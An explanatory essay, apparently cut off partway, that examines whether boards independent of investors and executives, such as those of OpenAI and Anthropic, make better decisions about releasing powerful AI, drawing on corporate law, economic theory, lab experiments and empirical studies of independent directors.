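# Do boards independent of investors and executives make better decisions about powerful technology?

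## What it means to separate a board from investors and executives

A company's board of directors legally governs it and can hire and fire its chief executive. At most companies, investors choose the board. A few companies that develop powerful technology do this differently, and the best known are the artificial intelligence (AI) developers OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees own no part of the company elects most of them. Both arrangements rest on the hope, so far unproven, that people who neither profit from a decision nor answer to the executives proposing it will decide more wisely when profit and public safety conflict.

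Separating a board from investors and executives matters for AI because a small number of firms decide what to train and release, while much of the harm from a bad choice would fall on people outside those firms. Economists call harm that a transaction causes to a third party an externality; pollution is the standard example. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect their risks, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. The company expected AI to have unusually large externalities, including national security risks and threats to humanity.

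Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the conflict to TIME in 2024. A company gains from having the best model on the market early, but the longer its researchers test a trained model, the surer they can be that releasing it is safe. The money at stake in releasing early has since grown a great deal. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 with $33.2 billion of revenue over nine months and about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising the same day to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires. How firmly he or a successor is held to that promise depends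 heavily on who sits on the board and who chose them.

### What a board does and whom it answers to

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are governed by Delaware corporate law. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board either manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, directors set long-term plans, approve major transactions, choose the chief executive and leave daily management to the executives. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove them with or without a reason.

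Venture capital firms hold a lot of power in young companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the usual bargain, in which the firms fund a risky business and insist on board seats and preferred shares with extra rights in return. Control of the board then lets them hire and fire managers or steer the company toward a sale. Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit in which the founder of the startup NetScaler had ended up with 3% of the company and the venture firm Sequoia with 60%.

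Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for a stated beneficiary or purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty bars them from putting their own interests first or breaking the law to make a profit. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before deciding and look critically at the information managers give them.

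Courts enforce these duties leniently. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted in good faith and with due care. To win a claim of carelessness, a plaintiff generally has to show gross negligence.

A conventional board has more legal freedom to spend money on safety than people tend to assume, and a director who votes to delay a risky product would seldom lose in court over it. The pressure toward profit comes mostly from stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out, and from the stock that companies often pay directors.

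### Votes and profits

An ordinary share carries both control rights, meaning the right to vote on or appoint the board, and cash-flow rights, meaning a claim on the profits. Companies can separate these rights.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares, of which investors own 800 and the founders 200. The investors collect 80% of any dividend and, with 80% of the votes, elect the whole board. Now the company gives the founders one extra share that pays no dividend but carries 1,004 votes. The founders then hold 1,204 of the 2,004 votes, about 60%, so they choose the board, though they still collect only 20% of any dividend. Next, the company gives a trust a special share that also pays no dividend and whose only power is to elect four of the seven directors. The trust now controls the board but has no claim on the profits. The founders elect the other three directors, and the investors,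 who put up most of the money, elect none.

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate the power to choose directors from ownership of equity. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the general vote, and its trust holds one share that elects four of seven directors. After the listing, each founder owns about 3.2% of the ordinary stock, or roughly 22% between them, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's foundation held 26% of the equity in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but it appoints every director. A Delaware company's charter may let any class of stock elect its own directors, and only the holders of that class then vote on removing those directors without cause.

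### Independent of whom?

Any rule that stops investors or executives from removing or overruling the people who decide is a form of insulation. It matters which group a rule restrains, and the term "independent director" tends to hide this. It means a director who is not an executive and has no material business tie to the company, but investors may still have chosen that person.

The New York Stock Exchange requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but its rules define independence narrowly. They disqualify anyone who, in the past three years, has worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in a twelve-month period, apart from directors' fees and some deferred pay. They do not disqualify large shareholders, because "the concern is independence from management". A partner in a venture fund that owns a fifth of the company could therefore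 count as independent, even though the fund put the partner on the board to protect its investment.

A board can also be shielded from investors without being independent of executives. Investors cannot outvote a chief executive who holds most of the votes, but such a chief executive also has no real supervisor. Anthropic is a subtler case. Its trust elects most of the board, which shields the board from investors. But Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee, a requirement meant to shield boards from executives. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

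Under the NYSE rules, the board itself decides which of its directors are independent, and OpenAI's board does the same. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, objects that OpenAI counts some directors as independent even though they have relationships with it through other entities.

### The main designs

A mission guardian is someone with the power to override investors for the sake of a company's stated mission. Companies and governments have tried to create one in several ways, but some arrangements that people describe in these terms do not give anyone that power.

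A nonprofit parent is a charity that appoints the directors of a business. The OpenAI Foundation has done this since October 2025 for OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. Delaware's attorney general made the Foundation's sole power of appointment a condition of not objecting to the new structure (Delaware News, 2025), and the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed ties that power to a special class of stock. The Foundation can also dismiss the directors. So can two-thirds of the shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain, although shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The Foundation has no shareholders, and charity boards of this sort usually choose their own successors, so it is up to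 the attorneys general, who supervise charities, to take them to court.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is the leading example of a trust with a special share. It is a purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries. The company picked the first trustees, and trustees have since elected their successors. They can elect and remove most of the directors, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust, but they mention no such right for the public.

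Foundation ownership is older and most familiar in northern Europe, where the founders of many industrial firms left controlling shares to a foundation that has no owners. The foundation's board votes those shares like any majority stockholder, so in effect it appoints and removes the company's directors. Outside shareholders keep their ordinary right to sue. Foundation board members generally choose their successors under terms the founder set, and a public authority or a court supervises them. Legally this looks much like a nonprofit parent, and the two differ mostly in purpose. A foundation-owned company is usually an ordinary business whose profits pay for good works, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit created a business to pursue a mission about the technology itself.

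The holder of a golden share is normally a government. The share carries vetoes or appointment rights and little or no economic value, and states have often kept one after privatising a company, for instance to block a foreign takeover. Other shareholders elect and remove most or all of the directors, so the share mainly lets the government refuse certain decisions rather than choose the people who make them. The government can go to court to enforce the terms of its share, and shareholders who object to a veto have to challenge the state.

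In a public benefit corporation (PBC), directors have different duties, but stockholders still elect and remove them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Those people cannot sue over the balance, but stockholders can if they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, listing cut the minimum stake needed to sue from roughly $22 billion to $2 million. Such a suit would still be hard to win, since a director's decision stands if it was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Israel called the PBC form "a flexibility, not a mandate". OpenAI Group and Anthropic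 are both PBCs, and both also have a guardian.

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes. The founders elect and remove the directors, while other shareholders can sell or sue but cannot outvote them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold such shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the rocket and AI company SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone holds this power, with Anthropic, where seven founders decide by majority how to cast their special share. In both cases the insulation protects executives, and it protects the mission only as long as the founders believe in it.

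### What would count as a better decision

A better decision could mean one made through a sound process, in which the directors had the relevant facts and enough time, they questioned the managers, and no one at the table had a conflict of interest. Delaware courts look at roughly these things, and outsiders can sometimes check them afterwards from minutes and testimony. But a board could follow every step and still approve a dangerous product.

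A better decision could also mean one with a better outcome. That definition seems more relevant, but luck plays a large part in outcomes when the harm is rare. A board that releases a badly tested model has not decided well just because no accident follows. People also disagree about which outcomes to count, since a delay that spares the public some risk may keep a useful medicine or tool from them.

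The case for separating boards from investors depends on whether a separate board decides better than a conventional one would have in its place. This is the hardest sense of "better" to observe, because nobody sees what the conventional board would have decided. Comparing companies with different boards is also unreliable, because the founders who set up trusts and nonprofit parents are the ones who worry about safety, and they would probably behave more cautiously under any board.

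Rare harms make the comparison harder still. If each model release carried a 1% chance of a serious accident under a conventional board and a 0.5% chance under an independent one, detecting that large improvement by the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power) would take between four and five thousand releases under each kind of board. A guardian's influence may also leave no trace, because executives who expect a veto will not propose the plan. A trust that has never overruled anyone might therefore be either fully effective or inactive.

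### Three tests

Since the comparison mostly can't be made, a more modest approach is to ask whether a board's structure provides what good decisions seem to require: room for judgment, competence and accountability.

A board has room for judgment when it is free to decide against financial interest. Legal documents secure only part of this freedom. They can give a board formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, but its real authority, or actual influence, depends on information and bargaining power. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal authority to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff.

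Independence can reduce a board's competence, meaning the knowledge and information it needs to decide well, because people with no ties to a company tend to know the least about it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers, and most boards have few other sources of information, so they learn about the executives' work largely from the executives. Anthropic's trustees have a contractual right to request information, but Morley and colleagues add that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

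A board is accountable only if someone can correct or remove its members, but that power almost inevitably limits the board's room for judgment. Investors may be poor judges of public safety, but they notice incompetence and can act on it. A board that picks its own successors could be wrong for years before anyone stepped in. OpenAI's shareholders can remove a bad director by a two-thirds vote, but Not For Private Gain objects that they could also use that vote to remove a director they find too devoted to the mission.

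The people who would suffer most from a disaster have only an indirect voice in how these companies are governed, through the governments that hold golden shares and the attorneys general whom voters in California and Delaware elect. Some have sued the companies directly. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

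## What economic theory and experiments predict

Economists have worked on parts of this problem for decades, mostly with charities, factories and ordinary companies in mind. Much of their disagreement about independent boards is over how willing a board is to give up profit for the public's sake and how accurately it can tell a dangerous product from a safe one. Cutting a board's ties to investors should make it more willing to give up profit, but several well-known models imply that it can also make the board's judgments less accurate, or leave nobody with a strong reason to notice when they are wrong.

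### A worked example

Suppose a company develops a series of products and its board decides whether to release each one. The total value to everyone affected is +1 for releasing a safe product, −6 for releasing a dangerous one, and 0 for holding a product back. One product in five is dangerous.

A board that counts only investors' returns releases every product, because the products sell either way and the harm falls on other people. The average net benefit to society is (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 6) = −0.40 per product, so society would be better off if the company released nothing.

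Now suppose a public-minded board takes over. Before each decision it gets either a warning or an all-clear, which it always follows. If these signals are right 90% of the time, the board releases 90% of the safe products and 10% of the dangerous ones, and scores (0.8 × 0.9 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 6) = +0.60. If they are right only 60% of the time, it scores (0.8 × 0.6 × 1) − (0.2 × 0.4 × 6) = 0, the same as never releasing anything, because one in seven of the products it releases is dangerous and the harm from that one cancels the gain from the other six.

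The ranking changes if only 5% of products are dangerous.

| Board | Score if 20% are dangerous | Score if 5% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| Releases nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys warnings that are right 90% of the time | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| Obeys warnings that are right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.45 |

When danger is this rare, the investors' board does quite well. A public-minded board with poor information does worse, because 38 of every 41 warnings it gets concern a safe product. Obeying the warnings beats releasing everything only if the board's information is right more than 76% of the time. A board whose information is right 60% of the time could raise its score to 0.65 by ignoring its warnings, but it would then behave exactly like the investors' board.

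The numbers are invented, and people disagree widely about the real ones for AI. Someone who thinks dangerous releases are common and very harmful has good reason to want a public-minded board even if it is only moderately informed, while someone who thinks they are rare has more reason to worry about how well informed the board is.

### Directors who cannot pocket the profits

Henry Hansmann, a law professor, made the classic economic argument for leaving the profit motive out of an organisation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He focused on "contract failure", which happens when buyers cannot tell whether they received what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of a donation for famine relief abroad and complex personal services such as nursing care. A donor who gives $100 to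 feed people abroad never sees the food arrive, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could ship $60 worth and keep the rest.

A nonprofit may pay salaries, but it may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it. Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint. Managers who cannot keep the money they save have less reason to skimp on quality, so donors and customers can reasonably trust them more, even though they cannot check the quality themselves.

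Safety testing has some of the same features. Customers cannot easily judge how thoroughly a developer tested an AI model, and neither can their neighbours, who might also suffer if the testing was poor. But Hansmann's argument only partly supports the AI companies' structures. He was explaining why buyers would choose a nonprofit supplier, whereas many of the people a dangerous model would hurt never bought anything and have no choice of supplier. The constraint also applies only to the guardian. The founders who run Anthropic own a good deal of its stock, and OpenAI Group can pay profits to its shareholders like any other company, so the people who run the tests and report the results can still gain from a favourable answer.

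Some scholars doubt that the constraint makes even ordinary nonprofits more honest. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (American Business Law Journal, 2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. The comparison might mislead because a nonprofit manager who would gain little by cutting corners may still do so if nobody is likely to notice, and nonprofits have no shareholders to monitor the manager. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) argue more broadly that the leading theories, including contract failure, do not explain why so many nonprofit businesses thrive without shareholder control. If they are right, Hansmann's account is at best an incomplete guide to when control without shareholders works.

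### Amoral drift

Another argument for shielding a board concerns what happens when anyone with enough money can buy control of it. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) begins with shareholders who care about more than money. For example, someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution presumably has some objection to owning a company that pollutes needlessly.

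In their example, a company can operate cleanly, earning $100 and hurting no one, or it can operate dirtily, earning $150 and causing $60 of damage to outsiders. Society does better with the clean choice, by $100 to $90. Each shareholder gives harm to others a weight λ, between 0 and 1, but only in decisions for which he feels responsible. If shareholders vote, someone who owns a share of the company prefers clean when

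100 > 150 − 60λ,

which means a λ above 5/6. In general, he votes clean when λ is larger than the profit given up divided by the damage avoided.

Now suppose every shareholder has a λ of 0.9. All of them would vote clean, so the market values the company at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and announces that, if he gets a majority, he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result and therefore feels almost no responsibility for it. If the bid succeeds, selling at $120 is better than being forced out at $110. If it fails, a shareholder who sold at $120 can buy back at $100. So they all sell, and the bidder switches the company to dirty, which raises its earnings to $150 and makes him a $30 profit.

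Nobody buys a dirty company to clean it up, because a public-spirited buyer would have to pay $150 for it and then own a clean company worth $100. As a result, companies that anyone can buy come to put little weight on the harm they cause, even when most of their shareholders would have voted against it. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

This is probably the best theoretical argument for a special share or a nonprofit parent, since a bidder who buys every ordinary share still does not control the board. But Hart and Zingales add that the drift may now be weaker than it was. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and the "poison pill", which lets a board dilute a hostile buyer's stake, in effect makes the bidder win a vote first. They think the remaining drift comes partly from directors and fund managers who wrongly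 believe that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. The argument also depends on shareholders judging an act by its consequences, according to a summary of the paper in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. A shareholder who follows Kant and asks what would happen if everybody sold might refuse the bid.

Hart and Zingales do not recommend independent guardians, although some people cite amoral drift in favour of them. They think a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors works well for charities, where most decisions are about who should get the money and "taste is more important than competence". In a business, they say, such a board makes it too hard to get rid of incompetent managers. They prefer to have shareholders vote on major policies.

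The decision to release an AI model is partly a matter of values, because someone has to decide how much risk to the public is acceptable. But the worked example suggests that competence matters at least as much, since a board with admirable values and 60% accuracy achieved nothing.

In theory, shareholder votes could prevent very large harms. If a release would cause damage worth twenty times the profit, a shareholder with a λ just above 0.05 would vote against it. Hart and Zingales, in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe shareholders who now push companies toward actions that may lower the companies' market value. But shareholders would have to know about the danger before the release, and they rarely vote on products. American securities rules let companies keep proposals about "ordinary business" off the ballot unless they raise significant policy questions, and the parties often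 go to court over that exception. At Anthropic, outside shareholders could not win such a vote against the founders.

The effect of competition between companies is less clear than the effect of competition for their shares. Suppose a factory can make 100 units at $4 each using a dirty method or $5 each using a clean one. When the price is $8, choosing the clean method costs the owners $100 of profit. When the price falls to $4.50, the clean method loses money, so the clean choice is to close, which costs the owners only the $50 they could have made with the dirty method. Hart and Zingales conclude that competition can make shareholders more willing to do the right thing because they have less to lose, although they concede that managers and workers may care strongly about keeping the company open.

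The harder case has two competitors, one of which has already chosen the dirty method and can undercut the other. If the second company stays clean, it may lose the market and the damage will happen anyway. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because someone else otherwise would. An AI developer that delays a model while a less careful rival prepares to release a similar one has the same problem. An independent board does not solve it, because the board controls only one company. The board might even decide to release the model for public-spirited reasons.

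### Who notices a bad guardian?

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that when the people who propose and carry out decisions do not bear the financial consequences, an organisation survives by giving the approving and checking to others. They find this pattern in large corporations, big professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. It supports independence from executives, which is half of the case for independent boards. By this reasoning, the people who built a model should not be the only ones who approve its release.

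Fama and Jensen are less encouraging about independence from investors. In a business, the shareholders are "residual claimants", meaning they receive whatever money is left after everyone else has been paid. Waste reduces what they receive, so they have a reason to watch how the company is run, and an outsider who spots bad management can make money by buying the company and replacing the managers. Nonprofits have no residual claimants. Fama and Jensen think this is deliberate, because few people would donate if their money could end up with an owner.

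Their answer to the question of who watches the nonprofit's board is that nonprofit boards contain few insiders and many substantial donors, and that people who keep giving their own time and money probably take the job seriously. This seems reasonable for an opera house, but it is much less helpful for a trust that controls an AI company, whose trustees need not have donated anything and may have only their convictions and reputations at stake.

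Anthropic and OpenAI still have investors, who watch for lost profit and would notice if a guardian squandered money. But nobody is paid when a guardian correctly stops a dangerous release, and nobody in particular loses money when it fails to stop one. In the worked example, a board whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60% would make society worse off by 0.60 per product, which is more than the difference between the 60% board and the board that cares only about investors. The investors would see the company release fewer safe products and more dangerous ones, and they might not mind if the dangerous ones sold well.

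### What executives tell the board

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which models a superior and a subordinate choosing a project. Each can work to find out which projects are good. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, the superior approves his proposal, since on average it is better than doing nothing. If neither finds out, no project is chosen.

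Suppose a board learns enough to choose for itself in 20% of cases and the executives learn enough in 90%. The board then makes its own choice 20% of the time. The executives get their way in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, and the remaining 8% produce no decision. The board keeps all of its legal power, but the executives have most of the real power. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate has more real authority when the superior is overloaded, the decision is urgent, or the subordinate answers to several superiors. A part-time board deciding on releases against a deadline would probably meet the first two conditions.

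Leaving executives some real authority has a benefit, because subordinates who have more of it show more initiative. Executives who expect a board to reopen every question have less reason to prepare good proposals. So a board that tries to recover all of its real authority may get worse ideas to choose from.

A public-minded board can avoid some of this by rejecting whatever it does not understand, but whether it should depends on how risky the typical proposal is. In the worked example, approving products blindly scores −0.40 when the chance of danger is 20%, so an uninformed board should reject everything. When the chance is 5%, approving blindly scores 0.65, so the board should go along with the executives. An uninformed board can limit harm when the danger is high, but it cannot tell good products from bad ones.

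Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira describe a further problem in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007). Boards both advise and supervise chief executives, and they do both better when they know more. A chief executive who shares information therefore gets better advice but also closer supervision. This is worthwhile with a friendly board, but with a tough, independent one he may prefer to share less, leaving the board to supervise him with worse information. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendlier to management.

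The same may not hold when the public's safety is at stake, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Executives talk freely to the friendly board, so it judges correctly whether a product is dangerous 90% of the time, but it sides with them and ignores half of its own warnings. They tell the tough board little, so it judges correctly only 60% of the time, but it acts on every warning. Suppose 20% of products are dangerous and releasing a safe one brings a benefit of 1. If releasing a dangerous product does harm of 6, the friendly board averages +0.10 per product and the tough board 0. If the harm is 100, the friendly board averages −10.24 and the tough board −7.52. At that level of harm, both boards would do better to release nothing, but only the tough board would be likely to insist on it.

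So Adams and Ferreira's point is strongest for ordinary business decisions and weakens as the possible harm grows. It also depends on directors learning mainly from the chief executive. A guardian that can question staff directly or commission its own tests relies much less on his goodwill. Another remedy is to have separate boards for advice and supervision, as in the German system that Adams and Ferreira also analyse, so that a chief executive can ask for advice without informing his supervisors.

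### Boards in the laboratory

Companies choose their own boards, which makes the boards hard to compare. Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, avoided this problem by creating experimental boards. They recruited finance undergraduates and MBA students and, for most sessions, put them in groups of seven with three insiders and four "watchdogs". In each of ten rounds, a monitor drew a chip from a bucket to decide whether a project was good or bad, with even odds, and only the insiders saw the chip.

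The payments gave insiders a reason to accept every project and watchdogs a reason to accept only good ones. Insiders earned at least $0.90 if the group accepted a project, whatever its quality, and at most $0.60 if it rejected one. Watchdogs earned $0.70 if the group accepted a good project, nothing if it accepted a bad one and $0.50 if it rejected either kind. The group talked and then voted in private. Insiders could vote yes or no, and watchdogs could vote no or abstain, so the four watchdogs could always block the three insiders. In some sessions, insiders who split their votes risked a fine.

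The theory allows a good outcome and a bad one. If the insiders report honestly, the watchdogs can trust them and everybody earns more. But the insiders could agree to call every project good. Watchdogs who expect this will reject everything, because a project they know nothing about is worth $0.35 to them on average, while a rejection is worth $0.50.

| Board | Good projects accepted | Bad projects rejected |
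|---|---|---|
| Seven insiders, no watchdogs | 17 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Three insiders and four watchdogs, new groups each round | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Three insiders and four watchdogs, same group throughout | 13 of 18 | 30 of 32 |
| Same group throughout, no talking allowed | 9 of 16 | 10 of 14 |

Boards made up only of insiders accepted every bad project. When watchdogs held a majority and members could talk, boards chose correctly in 93 of 100 rounds, although the watchdogs never saw the chips that showed whether a project was good. The fine for split votes made no measurable difference. The watchdogs' power to block projects seems to have been enough to make honesty worthwhile for most insiders.

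The third row probably matters most for real boards, whose members stay together for years. In four of the five sessions with fixed groups, the insiders tried to trick the watchdogs the first time they drew a bad project. When the trick worked, some watchdogs stopped trusting the insiders and voted down good projects soon afterwards. The last row fits Aghion and Tirole's concern about information. Without conversation, the groups got 19 of 30 decisions right, hardly better than the 17 the insiders got right on their own.

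*Board structures around the world*, a follow-up experiment by Gillette, Noe and Rebello, compared four kinds of board. Boards on which the watchdogs had a majority of one chose well in 93% of sessions, and removing more of the insiders added little. Boards with an insider majority still chose well fairly often, but they tended to accept too many bad projects. Two-tier boards, in which insiders and watchdogs met and voted separately, rejected too many good ones. A safety committee that meets apart from management might also reject more good projects. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm a bad release would do, and the stakes in the experiment were small, since accepting a bad project cost each watchdog fifty cents.

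Gillette and colleagues discuss whether students in a classroom behave like directors, and cite several studies in which professionals and students made similar choices. Some other objections seem more serious. The experimenters paid the watchdogs to want the right outcome, so the results don't show whether a foundation or trust will find directors who want it. The insiders also knew for certain whether each project was good, while AI developers are often unsure about their own models. A watchdog who approved a bad project could tell from that round's earnings, whereas a real board might wait years to find out, if it ever did. And the insiders could not threaten to resign or ask investors to put pressure on the watchdogs.

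The experiments support the claim that outsiders who lack expertise can still stop insiders from approving things for selfish reasons, as long as the outsiders really want to, hold a majority, and can question the insiders. This counters the view that a board of non-experts is bound to be a rubber stamp.

### Auditors in Gujarat

A much larger experiment tested the people who supply information instead of the people who decide. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a certified private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile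 plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit system for a random half of all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured 20% of the readings in unannounced visits. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

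Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust in their chimney gases, but the engineers who re-measured found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly for the plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the programme cannot explain the whole result.

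Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back, though the share of plants within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator with real power read them and acted. About a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the study.

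This is good evidence that people judge differently when those they are judging no longer choose and pay them. It does not show that independence alone was enough, because Duflo and colleagues changed everything at once and say they cannot separate the effects of each change. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests the bonuses had an effect of their own, although that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also warn that the findings may not carry over to other sectors or countries.

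Having a trust or foundation choose a company's directors corresponds roughly to the random assignment and the central fund. Those arrangements have no equivalent of the unannounced checks or the bonuses, since nobody re-examines a fifth of a board's decisions or pays directors for having been right. Doing so would be difficult because, although the engineers in Gujarat usually measured the same chimney again within a couple of weeks, there is no quick way to check whether a company should have released a product.

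The lesson may apply more directly to the people who test a product before the board sees it. A safety tester whom the developer hires, pays and can replace is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system, and an independent board that relies on that tester's report is exposed to the same problem. The tester's results can often be checked, because another team can run the same test on the same model. In the worked example, more honest testing would move a board from 60% accuracy toward 90%, and the gain would be the same whoever had appointed the directors, provided that they acted on the warnings.

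## Studies of independent directors in ordinary companies

In a widely used database of listed American companies, independent directors held a majority on about 76% of boards in 2000 and 94% in 2005, according to a draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007). New laws and stock exchange rules probably caused most of the increase. Researchers can compare thousands of boards, far more than the AI industry has.

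Nearly all of these researchers judge a board by how well its shareholders did, using profits, share prices or Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. None of these measures includes harm to people outside the company unless the company pays for it, so a board that made its shareholders rich by selling a dangerous product would score well. The studies are still useful here because they test whether independent directors can learn enough to judge what executives propose, which a board responsible for public safety also has to do.

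### Counting the outsiders

The simplest approach is to check whether companies with more independent directors perform better. In *Meta-analytic reviews of board composition, leadership structure, and financial performance*, Dalton, Daily and colleagues (1998) pooled 159 samples from 54 earlier studies. The samples covered more than 40 years and 40,000 companies, though some companies were probably counted more than once. The researchers averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight so that a fluke in a small one would matter less. The average correlation between board composition and financial performance was close to zero. Even with a correlation of 0.1, board composition would have accounted for only 1% of the variation in performance.

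Bhagat and Black followed more than 900 large American companies in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (1998, final version 2002). They scored each board by subtracting the fraction of insiders from the fraction of independent directors. A ten-person board with seven independent directors, two executives and one former employee would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Companies with higher scores did no better over the long run. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no sign that this helped.

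That last pattern makes the results of this approach hard to interpret. Suppose a company's return on assets falls from 10% to 4%, and its investors respond by bringing in outsiders who raise it to 7%. A researcher who compares this company with a healthy neighbour still earning 10% will conclude that outsiders are associated with worse performance, even though they helped. Researchers could also wrongly credit outsiders with a company's success, since a successful chief executive may feel secure enough to invite them in. A correlation near zero could mean that independence has no effect, or that several real effects cancel out.

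Alan Ellstrand, one of Dalton's co-authors, returned to the subject with Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues in *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance* (2026). They use a form of meta-analysis that can test chains of causes, such as whether a board changes how much risk managers take and whether that in turn changes profits. This is a sensible response to forty years of weak correlations, but pooling more studies does not remove the bias if those studies compared companies that had chosen their own boards.

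### When a director dies suddenly

To avoid that bias, a researcher needs a change in the board that is unrelated to how the company is doing. Resignations don't meet this requirement, because a director may resign after seeing bad news coming. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, point out that outside directors have good reasons to do so, since leaving protects their reputations and spares them extra work. They found that companies tended to do worse after a director left unexpectedly.

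Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, used sudden deaths instead. A heart attack or an accident removes a director for reasons unrelated to the business, and the share price adjusts within days. After allowing for movements in the whole market, the change in price roughly measures what investors think the company has lost. Nguyen and Nielsen studied 229 sudden deaths between 1994 and 2007, including 108 of independent directors. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average when an independent director died, or about $35 million for a typical company in the sample, according to HKUST Business School (2011). In a 2008 draft, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen reported no significant reaction to the deaths of executives or of outsiders with ties to the company.

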